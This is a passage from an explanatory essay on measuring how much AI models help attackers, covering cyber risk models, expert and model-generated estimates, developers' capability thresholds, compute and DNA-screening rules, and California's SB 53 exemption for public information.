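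Logarithms don't add in this way when steps are alternatives. Suppose a burglar can try both picking a lock and guessing its code, and each has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 19%. If a chatbot doubles the chance of guessing the code, the overall chance rises to 28%, a gain of 0.56 bits instead of 1.

Like the uplift ratio, the method fails when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant, which they assume doesn't currently happen. For a new kind of attack, someone has to estimate the number of attackers without an existing figure to start from.

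### Which numbers are guesses

The benchmark scores are measurements. The baseline comes partly from records of past attacks, which are incomplete because attackers usually reveal only their successes and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Specialists therefore reviewed the baseline estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three false ones, which is encouraging but limited evidence, since they ran only one test with one reviewer.

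The estimates of AI's effect on each parameter rest almost entirely on judgement. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert then looked for implausible answers.

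On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the model's. A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, which is more than the uplift in any of the trials in the previous section.

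Even the direction of an estimated effect can come from the way the model handles uncertainty. For quantities, the method calculates an average from a low value a, a most likely value m and a high value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is 5 to 100 attackers, with 10 most likely, which gives an average of about 24. If the estimate with AI is 5 to 20, with 10 still most likely, the average is about 11. AI then appears to have halved the number of attackers, though the best guess is the same. Murray and colleagues think this effect partly explains why the estimated harm fell in two scenarios. Their other explanation is that AI tools may mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

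Parameters can also depend on each other. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people may attempt them. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be useful, leading to 400 burglary attempts with a 40% success rate, or useless, leading to 100 attempts with a 10% success rate. The expected number of successful burglaries is (160 + 10) / 2 = 85. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 250, by the average success rate, 25%, gives only 62.5. In the cyber study, each random draw takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves some of this dependence. But the model doesn't directly link the chance of success to the number of attackers. Such links soon become difficult to add because, as Jackson and colleagues note, five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

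The cyber risk models also assume that attackers can get past every safeguard, so they overstate the harm from a well-protected AI model. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that an attacker gets access. That factor should apply only to the increase in harm, since attackers whom the AI refuses can still do some harm without it. Where a few events cause most of the damage, though, the method probably underestimates harm, because experts who estimate an average may give too little weight to rare disasters.

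The cyber researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They publish the figures so that other experts can say which ones they dispute and why, which is hard to do with a claim that risk has risen "significantly". The baseline may get harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers make it part of their routine work. They think trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure uplift.

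### What the developers' thresholds say

Aviation regulators already set limits on risk itself. According to Murray and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures preventing a plane from continuing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and describe them in words rather than numbers.

The table gives four examples. Anthropic's wording is from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and is taken from a quotation in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The last row paraphrases the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

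| Threshold | How much help | For whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with a relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
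| Google DeepMind, serious cyberattacks | Cuts costs or resources to a tenth or less | Attackers | Not stated |

Only the Google DeepMind threshold gives a number for the amount of help, which researchers can at least try to estimate. Murray and colleagues describe how Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the most expensive steps in typical cyberattacks, then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.

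"Counterfactual" in OpenAI's threshold and "otherwise" in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons both require a comparison, so these thresholds concern uplift. But "meaningful" could mean that a success rate rises by a tenth or that it rises tenfold. Jackson and colleagues say that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

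Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical, but applying it still takes judgement. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods together normally make AI development 9 times more effective in a year, progress at double speed would make it about 81 times more effective. (Speed is also measured on a logarithmic scale here, so doubling it turns 9 into 9 × 9.) Someone must judge how fast progress would have been without AI, and how much of the change AI caused. In February 2026, when an earlier version of this threshold applied, Anthropic said that ruling out that it had been met took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

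OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, it cited test results and expert assessments when it announced that it could not rule out capabilities at that level in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, for which it requires safeguards even during development. The classification doesn't include an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed or how much damage they would do.

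*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to a threshold that vague, although a developer could reasonably reply that it is more honest than a precise one based on guesses. Most of the researchers who did the scoring were at SaferAI, which also developed the six-step method, and their criteria reward the kind of risk modelling that SaferAI advocates.

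### Rules that count a quantity

Some laws use a numerical threshold that anyone with the right records can check. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Compute thresholds determine which developers have to assess their models, but they don't measure what the models can do. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about the same computing power to train, yet the unfiltered one contained much more knowledge of hazardous biology. Compute thresholds also have no baseline and don't account for who uses the model. They are useful because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when no one can yet run a trial.

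Screening rules for companies that make DNA to order use sequence length as a threshold. Under a 2024 US framework, these companies were to screen orders of at least 200 bases, and the minimum was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace that framework.

This is the closest any of these rules comes to counting bits. Each base carries at most 2 bits, so the two limits correspond to at most 400 and 100 bits. But length alone doesn't indicate danger, either in DNA or in a chatbot's replies. An order raises concern only if it also matches a sequence from a list of regulated organisms and toxins.

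A longer match is stronger evidence that two sequences are related. There are only about a million different sequences of ten bases, so a harmless genome with billions of bases will contain many of them by chance. There are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 bases, so a match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The number of bits therefore helps to establish a relationship, but the specialists who made the list judged which sequences are dangerous.

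A company could screen a chatbot's replies for door codes by comparing them with a list of codes. Matching all ten digits of a code is stronger evidence than matching two. But the company would need the list, and the screen would miss a reply that taught someone to work out the code.

### Information that is already public

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, which Jackson and colleagues summarize as risk that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching the level of harm that OpenAI's framework addresses. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's rules (OpenAI, 2026).

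The law excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. This makes public information the baseline, so repeating a door code that is already printed on a sticker on the door wouldn't count.

The other source can't be a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that the law covers. This prevents one form of risk creep, in which each developer points to the previous model's answers and claims to have added nothing.

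How much help the exemption covers depends on what "substantially similar form" means. The plain-English summary of a public wiring diagram helped the novice but not the locksmith. A court might find the summary similar to the diagram because both contain the same facts, or different because a novice can do more with the summary. The same question arises when a chatbot finds one page among a million, or combines details from ten public documents that no one has put together before.
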